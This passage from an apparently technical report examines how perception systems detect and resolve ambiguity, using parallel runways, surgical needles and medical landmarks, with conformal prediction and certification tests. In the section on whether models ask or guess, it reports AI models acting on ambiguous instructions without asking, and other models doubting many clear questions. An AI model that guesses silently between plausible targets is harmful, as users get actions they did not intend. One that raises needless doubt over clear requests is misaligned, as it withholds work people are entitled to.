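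Another simple check divides the second-best score by the best. A ratio near 1 suggests a close rival, but only if the two scores belong to different candidates. For example, if the offset of a single runway is measured with a standard deviation of 2 m on a grid of 1 m cells, the cell next to the peak has 88% of the peak's probability. Comparing the two highest cells would wrongly indicate a second runway, so the check has to group neighbouring cells into peaks first.

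Researchers have tested such ratios mainly in visual place recognition, where a system finds its position by comparing a camera image with a map of photographs taken at known places. Two similar buildings in different streets can cause the same kind of error as two runways. *On the Estimation of Image-matching Uncertainty in Visual Place Recognition* (Zaffar, Nan and Kooij, 2024) compares several checks on whether the best match is correct. One of them, SUE, calculates how widely the ten best matches are scattered on the map. *Through the Lens of Doubt* (Miller, Milford and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison with nine recognition systems and adds checks that use the ten best scores.

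Both studies measure performance by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a check rates every correct match as more certain than every wrong one:

| Check | Zaffar and colleagues | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best match alone | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Best match compared with second-best | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Scatter of the ten best on the map (SUE) | 0.77 | 0.71 |
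| Ten best scores combined | not tested | 0.92 |
| Detailed comparison of image features (SuperPoint) | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The ratio performs better than the scatter check in one study and worse in the other. The studies used different recognition systems and partly different image collections, so neither ranking reliably predicts which will work better in a new application. The detailed comparison does well in both studies, but in Miller and colleagues' tests it took 84 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for the combined scores.

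The best-performing fast check may be a poor choice for two runways. It compares the other nine candidates' scores with the best score by averaging two ratios, the mean score ratio and the ratio of the median score to the best. Suppose the best score is 0.90 and the others are all 0.45, so both ratios are 0.50. If one rival rises to 0.88, the mean ratio increases only to 0.55 and the median ratio doesn't change, while the ratio of second-best to best rises from 0.50 to 0.98. Averaging over ten candidates helps when many places look alike, but it makes a single strong rival harder to detect. Miller and colleagues also expect their checks to do worse in extremely repetitive scenes.

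The scatter check has a different weakness, which Zaffar and colleagues illustrate with two places that look the same. If the map contains 1,000 photographs of place A and one of place B, nearly all the best matches come from A, whichever place the camera is in. These matches lie close together, so the check always gives high confidence. It can also miss a second answer if the system retrieves too few matches.

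These figures measure how well a check separates correct matches from wrong ones, not how often it misses ambiguity or falsely reports it. If a system guesses correctly between two identical buildings, its match is correct, so an alarm would count as a mistake even though the image was ambiguous.

### Testing the shape of the posterior

Some models describe the posterior by a set of samples and don't list candidates. The system can then fit one Gaussian to the samples, fit a mixture of two, and see which describes them better. The mixture always fits at least as well because it has more parameters, so the comparison needs a penalty. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

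$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L},$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of samples and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the best fit. The model with the lower value wins. For a single quantity such as the lateral offset, one Gaussian has two parameters and a mixture of two has five. With 200 samples, the second Gaussian therefore has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1.5 × ln 200, or about 8. For equally likely runways at 0 m and 200 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m, it raises it by about 640.

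A better fit doesn't prove that there are two peaks. A single lopsided peak may also fit two overlapping Gaussians better than one, so engineers often add a test of how far apart the two are. Ashman's $D$ compares the distance between the means with the widths:

$$D = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}.$$

If the widths are equal, $D$ is the distance in standard deviations, which is 100 for the two runways. The usual requirement that $D$ exceed 2 matches the earlier condition for two equal Gaussians to have separate peaks.

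Hartigan's dip test checks for more than one peak without assuming that the peaks are Gaussian. It uses the cumulative distribution of the samples, which gives the share of samples below each value. The dip is the largest gap between this curve and the closest cumulative curve of any distribution with one peak. For two narrow, distant peaks, the dip is about half the probability of the smaller peak, so it is 0.25 for two equally likely runways. With 200 samples from a flat distribution, the dip exceeds roughly 0.04 by chance in 5% of cases, so the test would easily detect the two runways.

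The dip test is much worse at finding small peaks. If the second runway has a probability of 1%, the dip is about 0.005, and the test would need more than 10,000 samples to distinguish it from chance. A system that already has the other runway's location can count the samples near that location. With 300 samples, there is a 95% chance that at least one will fall there.

These methods look for separate peaks, so they don't help with the plain round cup, whose angle has a flat posterior. In that case, the width of the posterior is a better sign that the image doesn't determine the angle.

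### Two poses for a surgical needle

d'Almeida, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *PinPoint*, applied a shape test to real images. Their system tracks a curved needle that a surgical robot holds in front of a single camera. The needle is an arc of a circle, and when it tilts out of the image plane, two different poses can look almost the same. Like SteinPnP, PinPoint represents the possible poses by particles. It uses 50 of them, along with measurements from the robot's gripper.

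The study calls a video frame bimodal if it meets three conditions:

- BIC favours two Gaussians over one.
- Ashman's $D$ exceeds 2 along the line between the two means.
- The lighter Gaussian has more than 10% of the weight.

To create ambiguity, d'Almeida and colleagues twisted the needle by external force. PinPoint's particles met the conditions in 83.6% of these frames. A conventional particle filter met them in 28.9%, although it had 3,000 particles and used the same measurements. Such a filter repeatedly copies the particles that fit best and drops the others, so it can lose one of the poses by chance. In 62% of the frames, PinPoint kept two poses when the filter had only one. (The paper's conclusion gives 93% and 41% for the same comparison and doesn't explain the difference.)

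Nobody labelled the frames as ambiguous or unambiguous, so these percentages are not detection rates. A method that called every frame bimodal would score 100%. The paper gives no percentage for ordinary movements, so we can't even roughly estimate the rate of false alarms. PinPoint's particles may also separate partly because they repel one another, and a Gaussian with 10% of the weight is based on only five particles, very few for a pose with six coordinates.

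A small checkerboard fixed to the needle supplied the true pose, so the weights can be partly checked. When PinPoint had two poses and the true pose matched one of them, it always matched the heavier one. For the particle filter, it matched the heavier one in 60% of such cases. This is good evidence that PinPoint ranks the two poses well, but PinPoint may give the lighter pose too much weight. If that pose always has at least a 10% chance of being right, it should be right in at least one frame in ten, and it never was. Consecutive video frames are very similar, though, so the result may come from only a few independent cases.

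The 10% condition would be dangerous in a landing system. d'Almeida and colleagues justify it by arguing that a pose below this threshold would have too little weight to affect any decision. But with the illustrative landing losses, a 1% chance of the wrong runway is enough to make a go-around the better choice, and this test would classify that posterior as unimodal.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far produce an alarm. Conformal prediction produces a set of values that contains the true one at a chosen average rate, such as 95%, even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. A set with two separate pieces then indicates a second answer. Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction*, set out the version that suits neural networks, which needs only one round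 of training:

1. Train the model on part of the data and keep $m$ other images, with known answers, for calibration.
2. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when the value $y$ fits the model's output for image $x$ badly.
3. Calculate the score of the true answer for each calibration image, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Take the score at position $\alpha(m+1)$, rounded down, as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.
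5. For a new image, return every value whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration images and a permitted error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-highest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The true answer falls outside the set only if its score is among the 50 highest, which has a probability of 5%. This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, although a bad model gives larger sets.

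The method needs many calibration images when the error rate must be very small. At 1 in 100,000, the integrity risk used earlier, step 4 gives position zero unless there are at least 99,999 calibration images. With fewer, the method can guarantee only the set that contains every possible value.

The choice of score determines the shape of the set. Suppose that every image shows two equally likely runways at 0 m and 200 m, and that the standard deviation is 2 m:

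| Score | 95% set | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the midpoint, 100 m | −3.3 m to 203.3 m | 207 m |
| Distance from one runway, 0 m | −202.6 m to 202.6 m | 405 m |
| Negative of the probability density | −3.9 m to 3.9 m and 196.1 m to 203.9 m | 16 m |

All three sets have the correct coverage. The set in the top row is also the central 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end and includes all the grass between the runways. The set in the bottom row consists of the most probable values, so it leaves out the grass and shows that there are two candidates.

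### Sets with several pieces

According to *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), some well-known methods, including conformalized quantile regression (CQR), always return one unbroken interval, even if the underlying model predicts both peaks. The paper's own method allows gaps.

In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on artificial data with two equal peaks 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The target coverage was 80%.

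| Method | Separate pieces possible | Average total length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | no | 4.82 | 76.0% |
| CQR | no | 4.67 | 80.0% |
| Earlier method based on density | yes | 2.06 | 82.1% |
| Method of Wu and colleagues | yes | 2.07 | 82.6% |

These lengths are close to those for the true distribution, 4.67 for a central interval and 2.05 for two separate ones. The two density-based methods choose their thresholds differently but do equally well, so the improvement comes from the shape of the set.

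Wu and colleagues also describe a difficulty with unequal peaks. As the density threshold rises past the height of the smaller peak, a whole piece of the set disappears at once. If the second runway has a probability of 1%, the 95% set omits it and extends only 4.1 m either side of the first. The set includes the second runway only when the target exceeds about 98.8%. A one-piece set at 95% therefore can't rule out a second runway with a probability of a few per cent.

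A score from *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) behaves differently. It measures how badly a value fits each candidate and keeps the smallest result, so a value has to fit only one of them:

$$s(x, y) = \min_j\, s_j(x, y).$$

In the runway example, $s_j$ could be the distance from runway $j$ in standard deviations. The 95% set would then extend 3.9 m on either side of each runway, whatever their probabilities. With the 99/1 posterior, this set is about twice as long as the set of most probable values, but it includes the unlikely runway. The method also works when a detector lists candidates without probabilities.

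When the answer has several coordinates, a separate interval for each one produces a rectangular region. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) found that rectangles match the true distribution poorly in simulated examples, while regions of highest density match it closely. A rectangle covering two mirrored poses would also include combinations of position and angle that fit neither pose.

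Jonkers and colleagues tested region shapes on medical images in which a network has to locate anatomical landmarks. Their method divides the image into cells, has the network give each cell a probability, and uses the density as the score, so the region can have any shape and several pieces. The data included X-rays of human skulls and three-dimensional CT scans of the jaw, and the target was 95%:

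| Shape | Skull: coverage | Skull: mean area | Jaw: coverage | Jaw: mean volume | Jaw: median volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle or box | 93.4% | 45 mm² | 95.4% | 28 million mm³ | 483 mm³ |
| Ellipse or ellipsoid | 94.6% | 16 mm² | 95.0% | 2,972 mm³ | 73 mm³ |
| Any shape | 94.6% | 12 mm² | 93.2% | 66 mm³ | 51 mm³ |

For the jaw, the median volumes of the ellipsoids and the free shapes are similar, but the means differ by a factor of 45, so a minority of scans had enormous ellipsoids. The network may have confused neighbouring teeth in these scans, since most of the landmarks are on the crowns and roots of adjacent molars, and a single ellipsoid has to stretch to cover both teeth. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report how many regions had several pieces.

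In the same experiments on skull X-rays, uncalibrated 95% regions calculated from the disagreement within an ensemble contained the true landmark only 25% of the time. Agreement among ensemble members on a position doesn't measure how much human annotators would differ about it.

### Where the guarantee stops

Conformal coverage, like ordinary calibration, is an average over images, so it can fail on the ambiguous ones. In the earlier example, 2% of images show two runways, and the model picks the wrong one in half of those. A conformal method would widen the set for every image from 3.9 m to 4.1 m on either side, bringing average coverage to exactly 95%. But coverage on the two-runway images would still be about 48%, and the set for each would be a single interval.

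Mathematicians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual image unless its sets are uselessly large. Jonkers and colleagues describe a compromise called Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates separately for each category of image. If images with two detected runways had their own threshold, the same model would have to give them a set about 405 m long, which is useless for landing but a clear warning. However, each category needs enough calibration images, and the system has to assign new images to the right category. If the detector misses a runway, the image goes into the one-runway category and gets the short set.

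The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, which can fail even if the images look the same. Suppose 99% of the calibration flights were cleared for the left runway. If the airport then closes that runway for a day and sends every flight to the right runway, a 95% set that contains only the left runway is wrong on every approach that day.

A possible answer is hardest to detect when the model never represented it. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) examines an indoor recording in which a place-recognition system retrieved nine reference images for each camera frame. In one stretch, none of the nine showed the right place, although the map contained a picture taken nearby. Comparing the nine scores could therefore show only how the wrong places ranked against one another. The researchers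 deliberately searched for such a stretch, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

Shape tests also miss a second answer when all the samples come from one peak, because those samples pass every test for a single peak. Conformal prediction reveals such omissions only if they are common in the calibration data. If the model gives almost no probability to the true answer in more than 5% of the calibration images, the density threshold drops to almost zero and the 95% sets become huge. If this happens in 1% of them, the sets stay small and the guarantee still holds.

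Finding a missing candidate therefore requires information from outside the model. An airport chart lists every runway, so a system that detects one runway where the chart shows two can raise an alarm. At San Francisco, where a taxiway was mistaken for a runway, this check would have helped only if the list of candidates also included taxiways.

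## How can a system decide which candidate is meant?

Information from outside the image can also help a system choose between candidates. For example, a landing clearance names the runway to use, but the system still has to work out which runway in the image has that name. It can use a map, other sensors or further frames, or ask a person.

### The task

If the aircraft is cleared for runway 27 left, the system can use that as a nearly certain prior. An image of two identical runways leaves the prior unchanged, so the choice is only as reliable as the record of the clearance. Suppose the record is wrong on one approach in 10,000, perhaps because the controller changed the runway late and nobody updated the flight computer. On that approach, the system guides the aircraft accurately to the wrong runway. With the illustrative costs used earlier, a risk this small would not justify a go-around,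 but it is ten times the integrity budget of 1 in 100,000. Another instrument that reads the same record can't reveal the error because it will have the same error.

The system also has to match the name to a runway in the image. Picking the left of two runways works if both are visible, but at San Francisco a similar rule led a crew to a taxiway because one runway was dark. For a car, the planned route can indicate which traffic light applies. If the driver has left that route, the system may obey the wrong light.

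In *EgoUseBench*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to state a request in full. An AI agent watches video from a person's point of view and carries out a request on a simulated website, such as adding the product in the person's hands to a shopping cart. In 12 of the tasks, several objects fitted the request, and their positions distinguished the intended one. On these tasks, six models succeeded in 40 of 72 runs with the video and the original request, and in 68 of 72 when a complete written description replaced both. Part of this gain is unrelated to ambiguity, because with the description the models no longer had to recognise the object.

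### A map and a position fix

Suppose the camera shows one runway straight ahead, and the map lists two identical parallel runways 200 m apart. The aircraft must be on one of two centre lines, at positions $a$ and $b$. Another sensor, such as a satellite receiver, supplies a position fix $z$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(a \mid z)}{P(b \mid z)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(z-b)^2 - (z-a)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

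If the odds start out even and the fix falls exactly on $a$, they become $\exp(200^2/2\sigma^2)$ to 1. The right-hand column of the table shows how often a fix would land closer to the wrong centre line:

| Standard deviation of the fix | Odds when it falls on one centre line | Chance that it lands closer to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10³⁴⁷ to 1 | practically 0 |
| 50 m | 3,000 to 1 | 2.3% |
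| 100 m | 7.4 to 1 | 16% |

A position fix with a standard deviation of 5 m is enough to identify the runway. If the standard deviation is 100 m, the other runway still has a probability of 12%, far above the 1% at which a go-around becomes the better choice. Even in the best case, where the fix falls exactly on a centre line, the standard deviation must be below about 66 m to bring that probability under 1%, and below about 42 m to meet the integrity budget.

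Odds of 10³⁴⁷ to 1 are not credible, because receivers sometimes have faults that the Gaussian model does not include. Suppose one fix in 100,000 is faulty and may be off by any distance up to 1,000 m in either direction. The odds at 5 m then fall to about 16 million to 1. These odds are still more than enough to choose a candidate, but they now depend heavily on the assumed fault rate.

The map can be wrong too. If it omits a new parallel runway, the system may mistake the new runway for the old one and report a position that is 200 m off. The residual test wouldn't detect the error, and the map would contain no second candidate. If the whole map is shifted by 10 m, so is every position calculated from it.

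A position fix also gives only the aircraft's location, not the runway it should land on. If a crew has lined up with the wrong runway, a system that selects the nearest runway will select the wrong one too.

### Is vision still an independent check?

A camera is most useful when satellite navigation fails, for example because of jamming, but the system then also lacks an accurate position fix. Suppose an inertial system, which calculates position from measured accelerations and rotations, takes over, and the standard deviation of its position error grows by one nautical mile per hour, or 31 m per minute. The standard deviation passes 42 m after about 80 seconds and 100 m after little more than three minutes. A brief loss of signal just before landing may therefore be harmless, but after a longer one the estimated position no longer determines which runway is meant.

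Designers may also want to use the camera to check the satellite position, but this check is less convincing if the satellite position was used to pick the runway. Suppose the aircraft is on the left centre line and a false signal places it 200 m to the right. The system identifies the runway ahead as the right-hand one and calculates the aircraft's position from that runway's coordinates. The result is the same wrong position, so the two estimates agree.

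A satellite error of 150 m would also make the system select the wrong runway, but the two estimates would then differ by 50 m. The system might raise an alarm, but it would underestimate the error. The camera measures the satellite error correctly only up to 100 m, half the distance between the runways.

This can greatly increase the risk of an undetected error. Suppose the satellite position is wrong on one approach in 100,000 and the camera on one in 10,000. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on one approach in a billion. But if 1% of the satellite errors are close to 200 m, both sources are wrong and agree with each other on one approach in 10 million.

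The camera is independent again if it can identify the runway by itself. It could read the painted number, or recognise the left-hand runway by seeing the other runway to its right. But the number may not be legible until very late. The Delta crew at San Francisco read theirs from about 300 ft, roughly 25 seconds before touchdown on a normal glide path.

### More frames

When a new frame arrives, the system has to work out which object each measurement belongs to, a task called data association. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (Wakayama and Ahmed, 2021) summarises the standard methods. Many begin by drawing a gate around the object's predicted position and ignoring measurements outside it.

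Probabilistic data association gives each measurement inside the gate a probability of belonging to the object, then updates the estimate using all of them, weighted by these probabilities. If the gate contains two equally probable runways, the estimate moves towards the grass between them.

The same averaging causes neighbouring tracks to merge, as mentioned earlier. Suppose two aircraft are at 0 m and 20 m, and the radar measures both positions exactly. If each track gives its own aircraft's measurement a weight of 70% and the other's 30%, the weighted averages are 6 m and 14 m. If the filter then moves each track halfway to its average, the tracks end up at 3 m and 17 m. The estimated gap has shrunk from 20 m to 14 m, although the aircraft are no closer.

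Multiple hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid published in 1979, avoids this averaging by postponing the decision:

1. For each existing hypothesis, list the possible sources of every new measurement: a known object, a new object or a false alarm.
2. Turn each consistent combination into a new hypothesis with its own position estimates.
3. Multiply the old hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of the new measurements under the new one.
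4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and drop or merge the least probable hypotheses.

With two runways, the tracker keeps two possible aircraft positions 200 m apart. If it drops the correct one too early, later frames may refine only the wrong position.

A particle filter can lose a candidate by chance, as with the surgical needle. The typical filter that Vaswani describes copies particles in proportion to how well they fit the measurements, usually at random. If 100 particles start out evenly split between two equally good candidates and are copied at random after every frame, one candidate disappears after about 140 frames on average, which is less than five seconds at 30 frames per second. The result then looks certain, although no measurement favoured either candidate. Using more particles or a less random way of copying would delay the loss.

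Extra frames don't help if both candidates fit each one equally well, because the odds never change. If each frame favoured one candidate by 1.05 to 1, the odds would grow to about 130 to 1 after 100 frames, but only if the frames provided independent evidence. If the small advantage comes from a constant flaw in the lens, the 100 frames are worth little more than one, and a system that treats them as independent becomes overconfident.

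Deliberate movement helps if each candidate would change the image differently. Take the marker from the earlier example, which is 10 cm wide, 1 m from the camera and tilted by 15° in an unknown direction. If the camera moves 15° around it, the marker either faces the camera squarely and appears 100 pixels wide, or is tilted by 30° and appears about 87 pixels wide. This 13-pixel difference is much easier to measure than the original 2.6 pixels. However, the system needs to know which way the camera moved, because the wrong pose would fit if the direction were reversed.

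Moving sideways does not distinguish two identical runways, because a move of 10 m to the right changes the aircraft's offset by 10 m whichever runway is ahead. Flying closer may help by making the painted number legible.

A system also has to choose a useful movement. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests the broader skill of acting to obtain missing information. The best AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of 35 tasks. A landing system could follow a fixed procedure instead of choosing its own movements.

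### Asking a person

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo for such cases. A language model receives the instruction and a written list of the objects, and proposes four actions. The system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each option. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 example scenarios, then removes the options whose probability is too low. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

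In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. It succeeded in 74% of trials, close to the target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of them. When it never asked for help, it succeeded in 38%. Ren and colleagues report that, across their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

The quality of the language model mainly affected how often the system needed help. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 favoured certain answer letters regardless of the answers' content. Its plans still met the target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model.

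The guarantee assumes that the list of objects is correct and that the person answers faithfully. If the detector misses the metal bowl, the robot may not ask for clarification. Success rates of 75% or 85% are also far too low for landing, and higher targets require many more calibration examples.

People also make mistakes. Wakayama and Ahmed point out that a person's description may fit a different object or none at all, and that a robot that accepts it without question can end up with a worse estimate. Their method uses what the robot already knows to calculate the probability that the description refers to each object. Suppose a position fix favours the right-hand runway by 7.4 to 1, and a pilot who is right 95% of the time reports that the left-hand one is ahead. If the two errors are independent, the odds favour the left-hand runway by 19 to 7.4, or about 2.6 to 1, whereas a system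 that treated the pilot as infallible would give that runway a probability of 1.

A correct answer can also mislead if the two speakers have different objects in mind, as when the San Francisco controller answered about the runway while the crew were looking at the taxiway.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on web tasks for simulated users, gives an example in which asking the user a question did harm. In four runs, the agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated user answered 2025 or 2026. All four failed because the website had data only for 2024. A run in which the agent did not ask succeeded. Of the agents' 609 questions, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

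### Do current models ask or guess?

People usually notice when a question about a picture is ambiguous. In *RAcQUEt* (2024), 91% of human replies acknowledged the ambiguity by asking which object was meant or describing several. GPT-4o did so in 43.3% of its replies, the highest rate of any model tested.

Newer models often do worse when they have to plan an action. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models images of robot workspaces and instructions that fitted several objects. The models asked for clarification or held back in only 2.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so for none of its 420 ambiguous instructions. When the requested object was missing, the models did so in 41.3% of cases. More reasoning helped little. GPT-5.4 Mini held back on 7 of the 420 ambiguous instructions at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 2 at its lowest.

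These figures may exaggerate the danger, since some of the instructions could refer to two similar red bowls, either of which might do. The standard prompt also told the models to describe how they would complete the task and did not mention asking. When Yeke and colleagues added that holding back was allowed, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate of holding back rose from 15.4% to 88.3% across all types of problematic instruction. However, holding back was the right response to every instruction in the test, so a model that always held back would have scored 100%.

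*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) also measured unnecessary caution. The researchers tested three small open models on ambiguous and clear questions about images. They prompted the models to ask for clarification or answer for each possible object, and added a vector to the models' internal activations to strengthen this behaviour. With both, the models responded this way to 86.4% of the ambiguous questions, but also to 66.3% of the clear ones. When the vector's direction depended on whether a classifier labelled the question ambiguous, the rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%.

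Doubting even 17% of clear questions is a lot if ambiguity is rare. If 2% of 10,000 questions are ambiguous, the system would respond appropriately to about 147 of those 200 and unnecessarily doubt about 1,670 of the 9,800 clear ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) instead trains models to ask about ambiguous questions and answer clear ones directly, and tests them on a mixture of both.

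Success rates can conceal guessing because a correct guess counts as a success. Chen and colleagues included 28 tasks in which a question to the user would have identified the intended object. Six recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked in only 3 of 168 runs. Yet the four models with the highest overall success rates on the benchmark's main tasks succeeded in 78 of their 112 runs on these 28 tasks. In 69 of those 78 runs, the model had chosen an item while at least two objects were still plausible. The 70% success rate is higher than expected from a random choice between two objects, perhaps because the intended object was often the more prominent one.

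The models sometimes obtain clarification instead of guessing. In longer tasks that combined several difficulties, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so at 26 of 68 opportunities, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 9.

Designers of a landing system can require it to ask which runway is meant whenever two remain plausible and there is time for an answer, rather than leave this decision to a language model. At 70 m/s, an aircraft covers 700 m during a ten-second exchange, so the system should ask well before the aircraft reaches the height at which it would have to go around.

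## How should such systems be tested and certified?

Every system of this kind has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it must work. Designers can exclude ambiguous scenes from the ODD, for example by approving a landing system only for airports with one runway. They can instead include these scenes and test whether the system handles them correctly. Exclusion makes the system easier to build, but something then has to recognise the excluded scenes in flight.

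### Excluding ambiguous scenes

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, define an operational design domain (ODD) for a landing system whose first stage is an object detector. The detector is supposed to select the runway where the aircraft must land. They doubt that a detector can do this without further support, particularly when runways are parallel, so they restrict the ODD to scenes in which the aircraft is inside the approach cone of only one runway. An approach cone is the range of positions and orientations, relative to a runway, that a landing aircraft normally has. Cappi and colleagues add that the designers of the whole system must know about this restriction, because they may need to change the system's architecture or operating conditions.

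The first version of LARD, a public collection of runway images, follows the same rule. The cone extends 4° to either side of the centre line, measured from an aiming point 300 m beyond the start of the runway (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2023). An image may show another runway as long as the aircraft is outside that runway's cone.

This rule still allows some images with two runways. Suppose an aircraft is lined up with one of two parallel runways that are 200 m apart and start level with each other. The scene is outside the ODD until the aircraft leaves the other runway's cone, 200/tan 4°, or about 2,860 m, from the aiming point. Closer in, the scene is inside the ODD, although both runways are still in view. The rule then fails if the crew has lined up with the wrong runway, as does choosing the nearest runway.

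To apply the rule in flight, a monitor also needs the aircraft's position relative to each runway, which the camera is supposed to measure. Taking this position from a satellite receiver would make the camera less independent.

The monitor must be very reliable. Cappi and colleagues cite an automotive standard, ISO 34503, which makes designers responsible for ensuring that a system operates only inside its ODD. Suppose a second runway is in view on half of all approaches, the monitor misses one such scene in 1,000, and the system picks the wrong runway in half of the scenes the monitor misses. The system would then make one error in 4,000 approaches, which is 25 times the integrity budget of 1 in 100,000 used earlier.

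A list of approved airports would be a much simpler monitor, but it would rule out many flights. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Designers could approve some of these airports, because not all of them have parallel runways, but many of the busiest would remain off the list.

### Labelling several runways

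Bougacha and colleagues describe the first version of LARD as limited to single-runway airports. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images from 16 airports. The second version has about 110,000 synthetic images from 260 of the world's busiest airports, most of which have several runways. For each runway and landing direction, the researchers chose 30 random poses between 6 km and 280 m from the threshold, where the runway begins, and rendered each one with up to five flight simulators and satellite-image tools.

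The new labelling rule allows several runways per image. For each runway that could appear in the image, the software checks whether the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone, which now extends 3° to either side and starts at the threshold. If so, the runway is labelled "In ODD". If the aircraft is outside the normal limits but within twice those limits, the runway is labelled "Extended ODD". The researchers introduced this band partly because the image sources place the same runway in slightly different positions, so an aircraft near the edge of the cone may be inside it in some sources but not others.

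The rule has the following effect when the aircraft is exactly on one centre line and the neighbouring runway is 200 m away (ignoring small tolerance margins):

| Distance from the threshold | Angle from the neighbour's centre line | Neighbour's label |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 3.8 km | 1.9° to 3° | In ODD |
| 3.8 to 1.9 km | 3° to 6° | Extended ODD |
| 1.9 to 0.28 km | 6° to 36° | None |

Both runways are therefore In ODD for the first 2.2 km, or about 31 seconds at 70 m/s. If the runways are more than about 314 m apart, an aircraft on one centre line is never inside the other runway's cone.

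The bottom row is a problem for a system that has to choose between runways. With a 60° field of view and the camera pointing along the runway, the neighbouring runway's threshold stays in the picture until the aircraft is about 350 m away. But within 1.9 km the neighbouring runway has no label, so training treats it as background. A detector that learns this rule well will report only the runway the aircraft is lined up with. If the crew has lined up with the wrong one, the detector will stop reporting the assigned runway while it is still visible. The airport-chart check described earlier would raise an alarm, but it would also do so on correct approaches.

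### What the detection score measures

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match a labelled runway, and recall is the share of labelled runways that the detector finds. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), combines the two across all confidence thresholds and several requirements for how closely a box must match the label.

With the new labels, this score depends on whether Extended ODD runways count as targets. If they don't, a detector loses points for finding them, and if they do, it loses points for ignoring them. Bougacha and colleagues therefore propose an extended score, e-mAP:

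$$e\text{-}\mathrm{mAP} = \max_{J}\ \mathrm{mAP}(I \cup J).$$

Here $I$ is the set of In ODD runways, and $J$ is any selection of the others. The calculation uses the selection that gives the detector its highest score. Bougacha and colleagues compare this to an oracle that decides afterwards which of the extra runways were relevant.

They used the score to compare two training regimes for the same detector, YOLOv8. One treated only In ODD runways as targets, and the other included Extended ODD runways. The test images came from airports that the detector had not seen in training:

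| | Trained on In ODD only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, In ODD runways as targets | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| mAP, both groups as targets | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| e-mAP | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Extended ODD runways found, of 8,178 | 4,632 (57%) | 7,808 (95%) |

Bougacha and colleagues conclude that the wider training slightly reduces precision inside the ODD but works much better near its edge. The loss inside the ODD may come mostly from the scoring, because it disappears under e-mAP. For parallel runways, the wider training helps by keeping the neighbouring runway on the list until 1.9 km from the threshold instead of 3.8 km.

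Neither score measures whether the system chooses the assigned runway. A detector that always found both runways would score perfectly, even if a later step picked one at random. The oracle doesn't help, because it favours whichever runways the detector found and has no information about the landing clearance.

The average may not show how well detectors do when two runways are in view, because most test images probably have a single labelled runway and Bougacha and colleagues give no separate score for the rest. The test set contains 53,610 In ODD runways and 8,178 Extended ODD runways, which is about 1.1 labelled runways per image if the set has about half of the 110,000 images.

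### Testing the choice of runway

Engineers could directly test whether a system uses the assigned runway by running it twice on each two-runway image, assigning a different runway each time. If the aircraft is lined up with the left-hand runway, the correct offsets are 0 m for that runway and −200 m for the other. A system that ignores the assignment gives the same answer both times and fails one of the two tests. LARD 2.0 relies on a database of runway corners, so engineers could calculate both correct answers without collecting new images.

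Such a test would quickly expose a system that often chooses wrongly, but it couldn't show that errors are extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 independent approaches without an error. LARD 2.0 covers about 980 runways, counting each landing direction separately, so 30 poses per runway give at most 29,400 different poses. Rendering a pose with five tools tests the detector on different textures and lighting, but it doesn't produce five independent approaches.

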